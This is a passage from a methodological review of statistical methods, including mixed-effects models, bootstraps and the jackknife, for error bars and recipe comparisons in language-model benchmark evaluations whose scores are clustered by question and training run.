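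The paper also identifies a problem specific to regressions and other estimates that are not plain averages. Suppose one quantity has an error of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in an $N$-by-$N$ grid, and a second has an error of about $1/N$. If calculating the second involves the square of the first error, that square is also about $1/N$, so it changes the distribution of the second estimate however large the grid is. The matching estimator avoids this problem only because its own error is larger than the square.

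### A model with question and run effects

All these methods are designed to assume as little as possible about how scores depend on one another, but with five runs it may be better to assume more. A mixed-effects model keeps the split into question parts, run parts and remainders, and also assumes that they are all independent and normally distributed, with one constant variance for each type. In `lme4`, the standard R package for such models, the formula is `score ~ 1 + (1 | question) + (1 | run)`, where the terms in parentheses are the random effects for question and run.

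For the mean of a complete grid, the model has no real advantage over mean squares, but it can handle missing cells, extra dimensions such as judges, and several recipes at once. It pools the run variance across recipes, which assumes that this variance is the same for every recipe. The companion package `lmerTest` calculates the degrees of freedom by Satterthwaite's method or a refinement by Kenward and Roger, so the analyst doesn't have to use $\min(N,M)-1$.

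To compare two recipes, the formula should be

`score ~ recipe + (1 | question) + (1 | question:recipe) + (1 | run)`,

with a different label for each of the ten runs. The term `question:recipe` allows a change of recipe to help some questions more than others. It is easy to forget, and without it the model assumes that every question gains equally. In the running example this would be a small mistake, because the questions gain by similar amounts. It would be a large one for data like Akimitsu's economics problems, where the effect of the misleading passage varied widely. A model with only an overall effect for each problem and each AI model would give a standard error near the ordinary 0.4 points, when the two-way figure was 2.67.

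Leaving out a term can also make the error bar too wide. The first model fitted in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* had a random effect for each subject but none for each question. It therefore treated two AI models as if they had answered different questions, and the standard error of the gap between them was 1.57 points. Adding the question effect lowered it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test.

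A more awkward problem with few runs is that the software may estimate the run variance as zero. This happens when the runs' averages differ by less than we would expect from the remainder alone. In the comparison of two recipes, it would happen in about 3% of studies with five runs per recipe, 11% with three and 25% with two. The standard error is then calculated as if all runs were equally good, and in the five-run case it drops from 1.62 to about 1.0 points. Some programs print a "singular fit" warning, which is easy to overlook. The same paper describes a simulation in which both variance components came out as zero although the data were clustered, so the model became an ordinary regression without any warning.

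The ban on negative variances helps in the true-or-false test. In a large grid, the model's variance estimate tends to the largest of four variances (the two one-way variances, the two-way variance and the cell variance). Coverage is therefore above 99.9%, even though the model's assumption of independent remainders is badly wrong. The model's false positives in Cameron and colleagues' simulations show that this high coverage is luck and can't be relied on.

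Right-or-wrong scores are not normally distributed, though this hardly matters for averages over hundreds of questions. A logistic mixed model keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Its coefficients describe the change in the odds of a right answer for a given question and run, so they need converting before being compared with a gap in accuracy.

When there are few clusters, Lin recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses over conventional clustered standard errors. For a five-run comparison, a reasonable sensitivity analysis is to fit the mixed model, compute the two-way standard error with and without the subtraction, and check whether the conclusion depends on which method is used.

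### Methods and software

The table includes the jackknife and wild cluster bootstrap from the discussion of few clusters, because a grid can have both problems.

| Method | Requires | Protects against | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squares with a t multiplier | A complete grid and roughly normal run parts | Few runs | Fails with a dominant pattern in a degenerate grid |
| Leaving out the subtraction | Only the one-way variances | Negative variances and dominant patterns | Up to 1.4 times too long |
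| Largest of the three variances | A large grid | Negative variances and dominant patterns | Little help with few runs |
| Two-way jackknife | No coefficient that depends on one cluster | Unequal clusters in regressions | No proof for non-normal averages |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | At least six runs, preferably ten or more | Too few clusters | Loses some dependence in the other dimension |
| Menzel's bootstrap | Many questions and many runs | Dominant patterns | Too short in borderline grids |
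| Hounyo and Lin's bootstrap | Many questions and many runs | Dominant patterns and dependence between neighboring columns | No guarantee in one of five cases |
| Davezies and colleagues' tests | A large grid | Negative variances and non-normal averages | Conservative when the average is non-normal |
| Matching | Dozens of runs or more | All five cases | Often several times too long |
| Mixed-effects model | The right random effects and roughly normal run parts | Few runs and missing cells | Can estimate the run variance as zero |

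Evaluation software lags behind these methods. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that reads results from two widely used testing programs, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM, and computes intervals, paired tests and corrections for multiple comparisons. Its function for clustered data resamples whole clusters along one dimension, such as questions with repeated answers or passages with several questions. The paper describes no two-way method. The library's data format has columns for the question, model, score and repeated answers, but none for the training run.

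That is enough for a claim about particular trained models. In the paper's example, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models on MMLU were not significant after correction for all 36 comparisons. To make a claim about recipes, a team has to export the individual scores, add a column that identifies the training run, and use general statistical software. In R, `sandwich` computes the two-way standard error and `lme4` fits the mixed model. MacKinnon and colleagues provide a Stata package for the jackknife, `twowayjack`, and Hounyo and Lin have published code for their bootstrap. The matching interval and the simple repairs take only a few lines of code in any language.
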